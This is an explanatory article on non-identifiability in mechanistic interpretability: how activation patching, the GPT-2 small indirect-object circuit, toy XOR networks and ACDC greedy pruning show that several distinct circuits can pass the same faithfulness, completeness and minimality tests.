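# Non-identifiability of circuits found by causal intervention in language models

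## What is a circuit, and what would make it identifiable?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers try to describe the network's internal steps as an algorithm that a person can follow. In a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, they usually look for a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that supposedly carries out one task. They find circuits by causal intervention. They replace an internal value with another, let the rest of the computation run, and measure how much the prediction changes.

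*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the programme to work that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2020, which others then extended to language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers have since tended to refer to "the" circuit for a task. The definite article presupposes that only one circuit passes the tests, a property statisticians call identifiability. If several quite different circuits pass, the tests have not established how the model does the task, and a published circuit is only one candidate.

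### The transformer as a computational graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position in the prompt, and researchers call this list the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 that serves as the field's main test animal, the list has 768 entries. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back, so that the stream at the end is a running sum:

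final stream = token and position encoding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

The model then converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit gives that token a higher probability.

Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, contribute to the sum. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them) and adds in a transformed copy of the information there, scaled by the weights. An MLP block works on each position separately. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block, so it has 144 heads in all.

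Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to any component splits into separate terms, one for each earlier component. This gives a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and in which each edge carries one node's contribution to a later node's input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this the factorized view, in which every node has an edge from every node before it. An experimenter can replace a node's output, which directly changes what all later nodes receive, or replace an edge, which directly changes what only one of them receives.

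In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define a circuit as a subgraph S = (V_S, E_S) of the computational graph G = (V, E), with nodes V and edges E, that contains at least one path from an input to an output. This definition is permissive. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone have 2^144 subsets, roughly 2 × 10^43, and the number of edge sets is far larger. Nobody can check them all, so singling out a circuit depends on the search method and the tests that a candidate has to pass.

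### One patching experiment

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the most studied task in this literature. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". A corrupted version changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example for an open-source software library, runs GPT-2 small on both prompts. On the clean prompt, the logit of "Mary" exceeds the logit of "John" by 3.34, which makes "Mary" about 28 times as probable. On the corrupted prompt, the same difference is −3.20. Over eight such prompts, the averages are +3.55 and −3.55. They are equal and opposite because each prompt is the corrupted version of its partner.

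Activation patching locates the internal values behind that gap. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the three runs it requires. In the clean run, the experimenter stores the activations, which are the internal values that the model's components produce. The corrupted run provides a baseline. In the patched run, the experimenter feeds in one of the two prompts again, replaces a chosen activation with its value from the other prompt, and lets the model recompute everything after it. Any change in the logit difference is the causal effect of that activation.

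In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) overwrote the outputs of four heads in GPT-2 small (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, layer first, then head) with their values from prompts in which the two people had swapped roles. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 on clean prompts to −3.16. Swapping the roles in the prompt itself would, by symmetry, bring it to about −3.55, so replacing the outputs of four of the 144 heads produces about 94 per cent of the effect of changing the prompt.

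Patching the same four heads from other source prompts gave different results. The difference fell only to 2.45 when the source prompt had random new names in the old positions, but to −0.99 when the two names in the opening clause were swapped. Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads transmit two signals, the position of the repeated name and its identity, and that position has the larger effect. A patching result therefore depends on how the two prompts differ. The experiment cannot detect components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as those that register that some name should come next.

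To compare experiments, TransformerLens rescales the result:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

This formula suits patches that insert clean values into the corrupted run. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference, so a patched run with a logit difference of zero scores 0.5.

The components a researcher finds also depend on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising from noising. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and tests whether this is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run and tests whether the behaviour depends on the value it replaced. Suppose that components A and B both feed C, and that C works if either of them does (an OR gate). Noising only one of them changes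 nothing, because the other still works, so a researcher who noises one component at a time will miss both. Denoising one at a time finds both. If C needs both A and B (an AND gate), noising either one reveals it, but denoising either one alone has no effect.

Ablation is a blunter intervention than patching and aims to remove all of a part's information. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts. Resampling ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt, so it is a form of patching. Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's scores depend heavily on choices like these.

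### What a circuit has to satisfy

Researchers test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and running what is left. M denotes the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference on the task when only C is intact. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria in this notation, and most later work uses some version of them.

Faithfulness requires that the circuit alone behave like the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Miller and colleagues use the equivalent percentage, the logit difference recovered: on each prompt, 100 times the logit difference of the ablated model divided by that of the full model. There are two common alternatives. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full probability distributions over next tokens,

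KL(P_M ‖ P_C) = Σ P_M(t) log [P_M(t) / P_C(t)], summed over all tokens t,

and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which circuit and model give the same answer; Méloux and colleagues work with one minus that share and call it the circuit error.

These measures can rank circuits differently. Some heads push the correct answer down. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a circuit leaves out all of those heads and half of the heads that push it up, the logit difference may look fully recovered even though much of the computation is missing. KL divergence penalises deviations in either direction, but it also picks up variation unrelated to the task. Accuracy changes only when the top answer does.

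Completeness requires that circuit and model stay alike under further damage. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small,

where ∖ means "with these parts ablated as well". Taking K to be the entire circuit gives the simplest form of the test: once the circuit is gone, its complement, meaning everything else in the graph, should not be able to do the task.

Minimality requires that every node earn its place. For each node v in C there must be some set K of other circuit nodes for which

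|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

The set K is needed to handle OR gates. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical, separate sub-circuits, C1 and C2, either of which suffices for the task. C1 is perfectly faithful on its own but incomplete, because a model without C1 still does the task through C2. The union of C1 and C2 is complete, but removing any single node from it has no effect, because the other sub-circuit is still there. The contribution of a node in C1 shows only if the tester ablates C2 first.

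### The 2022 circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI) in three steps: it finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. They attribute this algorithm to 26 attention heads in seven classes. To their knowledge, their account was the largest attempt at the time to explain a language model's natural behaviour from end to end.

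| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | carry information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | detect at a name's second mention that it has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | detect the same thing by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
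| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

The S-inhibition heads are the four from the patching experiment above ("S" stands for the subject of the sentence). Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers soften predictions that would be heavily penalised if wrong. The team found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not overlooked any copies, they ablated all three name movers together. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent.

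The full model averages a logit difference of 3.56 on the task and the circuit falls short by 0.46, so it recovers 87 per cent. Every node passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1 per cent. The completeness results were mixed. When the team removed random subsets of the circuit, or one whole class of heads at a time, the circuit and the model still had similar logit differences. But when they searched greedily for the most damaging subset, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit lacks something that the model can use.

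In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" baseline circuit without any backup heads, negative heads or weaker detectors. It has 13 heads, half as many as the main circuit, and its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's. It is at least as faithful as the large circuit, so faithfulness alone cannot single out the large one. The small circuit is less complete when heads are removed at random or class by class, but both circuits do about equally badly under the greedy search. The membership of the large circuit is also partly a convention. The team kept eight backup heads because their effect exceeded a 2 per cent threshold, which they call arbitrary, and they report that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

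They traced all this by hand, backwards from the output. Three families of methods have since automated much of this work. ACDC goes through the edges of the graph from output to input and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once, and keeps the edges with the highest scores. It relies on a linear approximation, described in Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, that estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the metric. Mask learning attaches an adjustable switch to each edge and trains the switches by gradient descent until few edges remain on and the model can still do the task. Each method typically returns a single circuit, even if others would have done as well.

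### Identifiability

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together determine its parameters uniquely. The model y = (a + b)x is not identifiable, because observations of x and y determine only the sum a + b. If that sum is 5, then a = 2, b = 3 and a = 4, b = 1 predict exactly the same data, so more observations would not distinguish them. An extra assumption can make the parameters identifiable. For example, if the analyst has grounds to require a = b, both must be 2.5.

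Méloux and colleagues carry the term over to interpretability. An explanation is identifiable if, under fixed standards of validity, exactly one explanation meets them. For circuits, this calls for a task T, a criterion m that measures how far a circuit departs from the model M on that task, and a tolerance ε. Together they define a set of acceptable circuits:

A(T, m, ε) = { C ⊆ G : m(C, M; T) ≤ ε }

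The circuit is identified if this set has exactly one member.

Faithfulness alone cannot identify a circuit smaller than the full graph, because the full graph is a subgraph of itself and always matches the model perfectly. Identifying a smaller circuit requires a further criterion, and the choice of criterion can determine whether the answer is unique. In Wang and colleagues' OR gate example, C1 and C2 tie as the smallest faithful circuit, but only their union is faithful, complete and minimal. Identifiability therefore depends on both the model and the criteria, and a claim that a circuit is or is not unique has no definite meaning until someone states the criteria.

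Few studies state them this fully. Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit researchers typically claim only to have found a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one. Many circuits are bound to meet that standard.

Strict uniqueness is also a stronger requirement than most people would want. Two circuits that differ only in one weak edge violate it, though the difference does not harm anyone's understanding of the model. Méloux and colleagues focus on incompatible explanations, which are pairs that cover the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. How much acceptable circuits differ therefore matters as much as how many there are.

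### Non-uniqueness, noise, redundancy and backup

A finding that "the circuit changed" can have several causes, and the remedies differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues list non-identifiability, sensitivity to a method's settings and backup behaviour as separate complications of circuit discovery, but one experiment can easily involve more than one.

Non-identifiability concerns the set of acceptable circuits. It would remain if researchers had unlimited data and could check every subgraph.

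Noise in the discovery method is distinct from non-identifiability. A discovery algorithm works from a finite sample of prompts and often from approximate scores, so two runs may return different circuits even when only one circuit truly meets the criterion. More prompts or better estimates reduce this variation but do not resolve non-identifiability, just as more observations sharpen the estimate of a + b without determining a alone. Consistent results do not prove that a circuit is unique, because an algorithm with a fixed search order will return the same circuit every time even if thousands meet the criterion.

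Redundancy is a property of the model, meaning that several of its parts can each do the same job. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) gives a sense of how much redundancy there is by classifying heads from their weights. Applied to all of GPT-2 small, its method identified the three name movers of the IOI circuit and 21 other heads that copy names, six of which were among Wang and colleagues' backup heads. The ability to copy names doesn't prove that a head does so on IOI prompts, but the model clearly has redundant parts.

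Redundancy makes non-identifiability likely but doesn't guarantee it, because a criterion like completeness can require the circuit to include all the duplicates. A loose tolerance can also cause non-identifiability without any redundancy. Suppose ten edges each add a tenth of the logit difference, and no edge can make up for the loss of another. If the tolerance is 20 per cent, any eight of them pass, which gives 45 acceptable eight-edge circuits.

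Backup is a form of redundancy in which one component contributes little until another breaks. In an example from TransformerLens, head 9.9, the strongest name mover on the eight prompts, directly adds 2.99 to the logit difference of 3.55. Subtracting its contribution would leave 0.57 (the figures are rounded), but 2.92 remained after zero ablation at the last position. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had become less negative by about 1, the backup head 10.10 had added about 0.8, and several smaller changes made up the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another study in which later components compensated for about 70 per cent of a lost contribution.

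This complicates any method that works by ablation. In the OR gate with C1 and C2, both sub-circuits run in the intact model, so an explanation that mentions only one omits something the model uses. A backup head contributes little in the intact model, so whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether the circuit should describe what the model does or what it could do after damage. The ablation that reveals the backup head also changes the computation under study. Ablating a name mover makes it look less important than it is, because other heads compensate for its loss.

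### Where and what

A subgraph is only half of the explanation that mechanistic interpretability seeks. Méloux and colleagues treat a full explanation as a circuit together with a mapping from its activations to the variables of an algorithm. The circuit is where in the network the computation takes place, and the mapping specifies what the computation is. Either one can fail to be unique while the other is fixed.

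Nanda gives an example in which two algorithms fit the same patching result. Patching the residual stream on IOI prompts shows that the decisive information is at the second mention of the subject in the early layers and moves to the final position around layers 7 and 8. On the accepted account, earlier heads have already detected that the name is repeated, and the heads in layers 7 and 8 move that information to the final position. But those heads could instead move the name itself, and later layers could then copy every earlier name except that one. This patching experiment would give the same result in both cases, because it shows where information goes, not what the model computes from it. Wang and colleagues needed other experiments, including those with exchanged positions and random names, to narrow down what the heads transmit.

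The algorithm attributed to a circuit can also change when researchers study a different range of tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reproduced the IOI circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and argued that part of it carries out a more general procedure, copying one item from a list of candidates. The components are the same, but "find the indirect object" is no longer the best description of what they do.

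Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it, a strategy that Méloux and colleagues call where-then-what. Others use causal abstraction, which starts from a candidate algorithm and searches the network for activations that behave like the algorithm's variables under intervention. Both strategies can fail to give a unique result at either stage. In the first, several circuits may reproduce the behaviour, and a single circuit may have several interpretations. In the second, several algorithms may fit the network, and any one of them may fit it in more than one place.

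## How many explanations fit a network small enough to check them all?

A computer can list and test every candidate circuit in a network with a handful of neurons. Méloux and colleagues did this with miniature multi-layer perceptrons, which have no attention heads and in which each neuron passes its output to every neuron of the next layer. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, which take zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For each trained network, they searched for explanations of which logic gates it computes and where, and counted those that perfectly met the field's existing criteria.

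### One XOR network worked by hand

*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about this work, replaces the trained network with one whose weights are simple enough to follow on paper. It has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = σ(x1 − 1/2)

h2 = σ(x2 − 1/2)

h3 = σ(x1 + x2 − 3/2)

y = σ(h1 + h2 − 2h3 − 1/2)

Here σ is a steep S-shaped function that outputs practically 1 for the positive values that occur in this network and practically 0 for the negative ones. So h1 and h2 copy the inputs, and h3 is active only when both inputs are 1.

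In the post, two students explain the network. Alice finds two signals in the hidden layer, a1 = h1 − h3 and a2 = h2 − h3. Bob finds two others, b1 = 1 − h3 and b2 = h1 + h2 − h3.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
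| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's signals mean "x1 but not x2" and "x2 but not x1", and she reads the output neuron as an OR gate, σ(a1 + a2 − 1/2). Bob's signals mean "not both" (NAND) and "at least one" (OR), and he reads the output neuron as an AND gate, σ(b1 + b2 − 3/2). Both expressions reduce to σ(h1 + h2 − 2h3 − 1/2), so both students describe the network correctly but disagree about what its output neuron does.

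Intervening on the signals does not rule out either explanation. Suppose an experimenter takes a1 from the input (1, 0) and a2 from the input (0, 1), so that both equal 1, which happens on no actual input. Alice's OR gate would output 1, and the network, whose hidden layer is then (1, 1, 0), also outputs 1. Taking b1 from (1, 1) and b2 from (0, 0) makes both of Bob's signals 0, for example with a hidden layer of (1, 0, 1). Bob's AND gate would output 0, and so does the network.

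The circuit, on the other hand, is almost unique, so Alice and Bob would agree about where the computation happens even though they disagree about what it is. The network has nine possible edges and therefore 512 sets of edges. A subgraph needs the path from x1 through h1 to output 1 on (1, 0), and the path from x2 through h2 to output 1 on (0, 1). With both paths in place, it will wrongly output 1 on (1, 1) unless it also includes h3 and both of its inputs. Only four of the 512 edge sets compute XOR, and they differ only in whether they include the two edges with a weight of zero.

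### Counting circuits, gates and mappings

The where-then-what search has two stages. The first lists the subgraphs of a network and runs each one without the rest of the network. A circuit is perfect if its circuit error is zero.

The second stage looks for ways to read each perfect circuit as logic gates. It assigns gates to single neurons, whereas Alice and Bob built their signals from several. Each reading includes a mapping from a neuron's activations to 0 or 1, since trained neurons seldom produce clean zeros and ones. For example, a hidden neuron might have activations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The neuron is an OR gate if only 0.1 counts as 0, a copy of the first input if both 0.1 and 0.4 count as 0, and an AND gate if only 0.9 counts as 1.

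A reading is valid if, on every input, each neuron has the value its gate should return given the values of the neurons that feed it. A reading in which both hidden neurons copy the first input fails, because the output neuron would receive the same values for (0, 0) and (0, 1), and XOR must return different results for those inputs. Reading the first hidden neuron as OR and the second as AND works, and so do several other combinations.

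The other search, what-then-where, applies the causal abstraction strategy to formulas such as Alice's. Its criterion is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The experimenter copies the values of the chosen neurons from a run on one input into a run on another, makes the corresponding swap in the formula, and checks whether the two outputs agree. A mapping is perfect if the outputs agree every time, and a perfect mapping is minimal if no smaller part of it is also perfect.

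For one XOR network, the first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 complete explanations in total. The second search found 159 perfect minimal mappings.

The figure of 159 is a lower bound, because the team tested only two candidate algorithms. XOR has many other formulas, and each one that fits the network would add its own mappings. The figure of 45,500 also leaves out explanations like Alice's and Bob's, whose signals are combinations of neurons. The computation needed for a full count grows very quickly with network size. In a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output, widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five raises the number of edges from 10 to 40 and the number of edge sets from 1,024 to about 1.1 trillion.

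### Width, training and the difficulty of the task

Wider networks had far more explanations. As the hidden width increased from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first search never found exactly one interpretation for a network. Méloux and colleagues also varied the length of training and added noise to the training data, but neither change eliminated the non-identifiability.

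Training one network on several gates at once, up to four, lowered the number of explanations that fit, though not to one. A likely reason is that a hidden neuron serving several outputs has less freedom in what it can represent.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, looks more systematically for the conditions under which a network has only one circuit, again using small perceptrons and Boolean tasks. Uniqueness correlated only weakly with L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and so drives many of them to zero, although sparse networks might be expected to have fewer circuits because they have fewer working parts. It also correlated only weakly with orthogonalisation, which discourages neurons from duplicating each other. Hidden width had a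 strong effect and, as before, wider layers had more equivalent circuits.

Task complexity was also a strong predictor. As the task became simpler, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, while the circuits became more redundant. This fits the result for several gates, since an easy task leaves a network with spare capacity. It also means the number of circuits can rise while the number of distinct causal pathways falls.

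### Do the counts exaggerate the problem?

A test on four inputs is very weak. There are only 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, so if a subgraph's four outputs were random, it would have a one in sixteen chance of passing. In a network with 1,024 edge sets, 64 would pass by chance on average. Real subgraphs' outputs are not random, but the calculation shows how little a perfect score on XOR proves, and some of the 85 circuits may well fail once the inputs are not exactly zero or one.

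Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this weakness with a much stricter test. They require a circuit to stay within a set tolerance of the model at every point of a continuous region around the test inputs. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a formal verifier, a program that can prove that the two outputs never differ by more than the tolerance. They also apply this method to ablation, covering a continuous range of replacement values for the parts outside the circuit. On image classifiers, they report that even infinitesimal perturbations broke circuits found by the usual sampling methods. Such a test would presumably shorten the list for XOR, but it cannot by itself guarantee that only one circuit remains, because proving that one circuit matches the model does not rule out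 a similar proof for another.

A different objection to the standalone test is that a subgraph giving the right answers in isolation may contribute little to them when the rest of the network is running. This applies to the 85 circuits but not the 159 mappings, because the interchange interventions used to test the mappings leave the rest of the network in place.

The most damaging objection is that many of the counted explanations hardly differ. The four edge sets in the worked example are really one circuit. Similarly, reading a neuron's high activation as 0 instead of 1 turns an AND gate into a NAND gate and changes the next gate to match, but reveals nothing new about the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related point. Because circuits and interpretations have a many-to-many relationship, it treats comparing individual circuits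 as ill-defined and compares classes of equivalent circuits instead.

So the raw totals are a poor measure of how many different mechanisms a network contains, and 45,500 is not the number of rival theories of one XOR network. Even so, the explanation is not unique, because Alice's and Bob's accounts assign different gates to the same neuron, and no relabelling of zeros and ones in their signals turns one account into the other.

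### Which tests narrow the field?

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. How much this helps depends on what they mean by smallest, as a toy example from Hadad and colleagues shows. It has six nodes. The first, v1, copies the input x2. The next two, v2 and v3, copy x1. The nodes v4 and v5 each compute x1 XOR x2, and v6 is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which equals x2 because everything except v1 cancels out. Of the 64 subsets of nodes, 16 give the right output on every input. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality, and each grade admits fewer of the 16:

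| Grade | Requirement | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks the circuit | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | 1 |

The set {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal because it stops working if any one node is removed, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which works alone. The set {v2, v4} is subset-minimal because no smaller subset of it works, even though it computes x2 indirectly. Only the strictest grade of minimality identifies {v1} uniquely.

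Even that grade can leave circuits tied, as it does with the two sub-circuits of Wang and colleagues' OR gate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by three of the four researchers behind the XOR counts and a new colleague, studies a version with two nodes, A and B, which both copy the input. Intervening on single nodes breaks the tie by eliminating both one-node circuits. If the input is 1 and the experimenter sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit {A}, in which B is always zero, outputs 0. The same test on B eliminates {B}. Only the larger circuit {A, B} responds to every intervention as the network does.

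The paper's general rule is that adding queries, the questions a tester is allowed to ask of a network, can shrink the set of explanations that fit but never enlarge it. If the evidence covers only inputs and outputs, a report on this network should say that either pathway suffices.

A series on the forum LessWrong called "Which Circuit is it?" adds queries in this way. Its network computes XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several sets of neurons scored perfectly on the four inputs. Many of these sets were not contained in one another, and each worked with several choices of edges. The series first compares the sets, keeping the version of each with the most edges, and concentrates on two leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44. The last tests, in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treat the circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, and patch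 values between a clean and a corrupted run.

| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Add random noise to the inputs | All candidates start to disagree with the network; 34 and 44 stay close |
| Scale the inputs up, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10) | No clear winner |
| Change neurons inside the circuit, within their normal range | 34 follows the network slightly better than 44 |
| Change neurons inside the circuit to extreme values | Most candidates pass |
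| Change neurons outside the circuit, within their normal range | 34 and 44 both pass |
| Change neurons outside the circuit to extreme values | All candidates fail |
| Sufficiency: put the clean circuit into the corrupted run | Several candidates score perfectly |
| Necessity: put the corrupted circuit into the clean run | Several candidates score perfectly |
| Completeness: put the clean environment into the corrupted run and see whether the right answer stays away | 34 alone scores highest |
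| Independence: put the corrupted environment into the clean run and see whether the right answer survives | 34 alone scores highest |

Widening the range of inputs did little to separate the candidate circuits. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the input tests did separate them, but different tests favored different circuits. Circuit 44 was more robust to noise than circuit 47 but less robust to scaled inputs. Some circuits outperformed the full network under noise.

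The extreme interventions were uninformative for different reasons. Inside the circuit, large values move the neurons onto the flat part of their activation function, where all candidates behave alike. Outside it, a large enough change to almost any connected neuron will alter the output, so a circuit smaller than the network has little chance of passing.

Several candidates tied on sufficiency, the test closest to ordinary faithfulness, but circuit 34 scored highest on completeness, which depends on the effect of the neurons outside the circuit. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' argument for requiring completeness as well as faithfulness. However, the finding comes from one tiny network, and scoring highest is a weaker result than being the only circuit to pass.

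All the different sets of edges among the neurons of circuit 34 also had the same scores on all four patching tests, including sets that are not contained in one another. These tests could therefore be used to choose the neurons but not the edges between them.

### From toy networks to larger ones

Méloux and colleagues found that the problem grew with the size of their networks and persisted through every change they made to training, which they offer as evidence that it also affects models trained on real data. They also trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and found 3,209 valid circuits in a part of the network small enough to search exhaustively. The whole network has at least this many, because each can be combined with the untouched remainder to give a valid circuit. The MNIST result also weakens the objection about four inputs, since a network that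 reads images handles far more varied inputs than an XOR network.

In the toy networks, extra width increased the number of explanations and extra tasks reduced it. A language model has vastly more of both, and the XOR experiments cannot show which effect is stronger at that scale. Méloux and colleagues left this question open, and later work suggests that non-identifiability persists in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues find evidence of it in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) adds that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

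## Why does greedy pruning return a different circuit when edges are visited in another order?

The exhaustive counts are infeasible for GPT-2 small, whose computational graph has 32,923 edges in a common version that splits each attention head into several nodes. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) instead tests each edge once. It is greedy: it decides whether to keep an edge based on the immediate effect of deleting it, and never revisits the decision. The result can therefore depend on the order in which it tests the edges.

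### The algorithm and its threshold

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the full graph and prune backwards from the output. With M for the model, C for what remains of the graph and τ for a threshold that the user picks, the procedure is:

```
C ← every edge in the graph
for each node v, from the output back to the input:
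    for each edge w → v:
        C′ ← C without w → v
        if KL(M ‖ C′) − KL(M ‖ C) < τ:
            C ← C′
return C
```

Deleting an edge here means resampling ablation with a corrupted prompt, and the KL divergence is an average over all the prompts.

The outer loop follows reverse topological order, so the search reaches a node only after dealing with every node it feeds into. The inner loop has no such order, because heads in the same layer work in parallel and their numbers are arbitrary. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a hyperparameter, a setting left to the user. They normally went from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. But they got better circuits by taking heads in increasing order in one experiment, where a two-layer model had to continue repeated sequences, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs"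 with "ley".

The threshold τ controls the size of the circuit. On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. A run with τ = 0.00398 kept 443 edges and included heads that were not in their circuit.

The test in the pseudocode compares τ with the increase in KL divergence at each step, not with the total, so small increases can add up. If τ is 0.05 and deleting each of ten edges adds 0.03 to the divergence, ACDC deletes all ten and ends with a divergence of 0.30, six times the threshold. In the run that kept 443 edges, the 32,480 deletions could in principle have added up to a divergence of about 129. The threshold alone therefore guarantees very little about the finished circuit, so researchers have to measure its faithfulness separately.

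Hadad and colleagues define greedy search with a different test, which requires the whole circuit to stay faithful, for example by keeping KL(M ‖ C′) below τ. This limits the total divergence, but earlier deletions leave less room for later ones. In the same example, the search deletes the first edge it visits and keeps the other nine, because a second deletion would bring the divergence to 0.06. It can return ten different circuits, depending on which edge it visits first, whereas the step-by-step test gives the same result in any order.

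The choice of metric also affects how much the circuit depends on visiting order. Conmy and colleagues tried a version of ACDC that matches the model's logit difference instead of minimising KL divergence. Within a single run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, against a target of about 3.55. While it is above the target, removing a helpful component brings it closer to the target, so the search removes components that it would have kept a few steps earlier or later. They found that this made the results more dependent on order, and they recommend KL divergence as the least flawed metric they tried.

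### Six interchangeable edges

A small example shows how redundancy produces the same effect even when nothing accumulates. Six edges, a to f, feed one node, which works as long as any two of them carry clean values. The KL divergence is 0 with two or more edges intact, 0.5 with one and 2 with none, and τ is 0.1. In alphabetical order, the search goes as follows:

| Edge visited | Edges left if deleted | Increase in KL | Decision |
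|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | delete |
| b | 4 | 0 | delete |
| c | 3 | 0 | delete |
| d | 2 | 0 | delete |
| e | 1 | 0.5 | keep |
| f | 1 | 0.5 | keep |

The result is {e, f}. In reverse alphabetical order it would be {a, b}. In general, if any r of k interchangeable edges are enough, the search keeps the last r it visits, and the number of circuits it can return is

k! / (r! (k − r)!),

which is 15 for k = 6 and r = 2. Each of the 15 pairs results from 48 of the 720 possible orders. Two orders picked at random lead to the same pair one time in 15, and to pairs with no edge in common six times in 15. All the pairs are equally faithful and equally small, and no edge belongs to all of them.

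Order makes no difference in a serial chain. Suppose the input feeds A, A feeds B, B feeds the output, and the task needs every step. Deleting any of the three edges breaks the circuit, so greedy pruning keeps all three whatever order it visits them in.

Real networks combine the two patterns. Suppose two long chains run in parallel and either one suffices. ACDC works backwards from the output, so it reaches the last edge of each chain first, and it deletes whichever of these two edges it visits first. The rest of that chain no longer reaches the output, so deleting it has no effect and ACDC removes it too. The order in which ACDC visits two edges near the output can therefore determine which chain remains in the circuit.

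### AND gates, OR gates and sums

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds an ADDER gate to the AND and OR gates and describes circuits as combinations of the three. An ADDER gate sums the contributions of its inputs. For the parallel edges, r = k is an AND gate and r = 1 is an OR gate.

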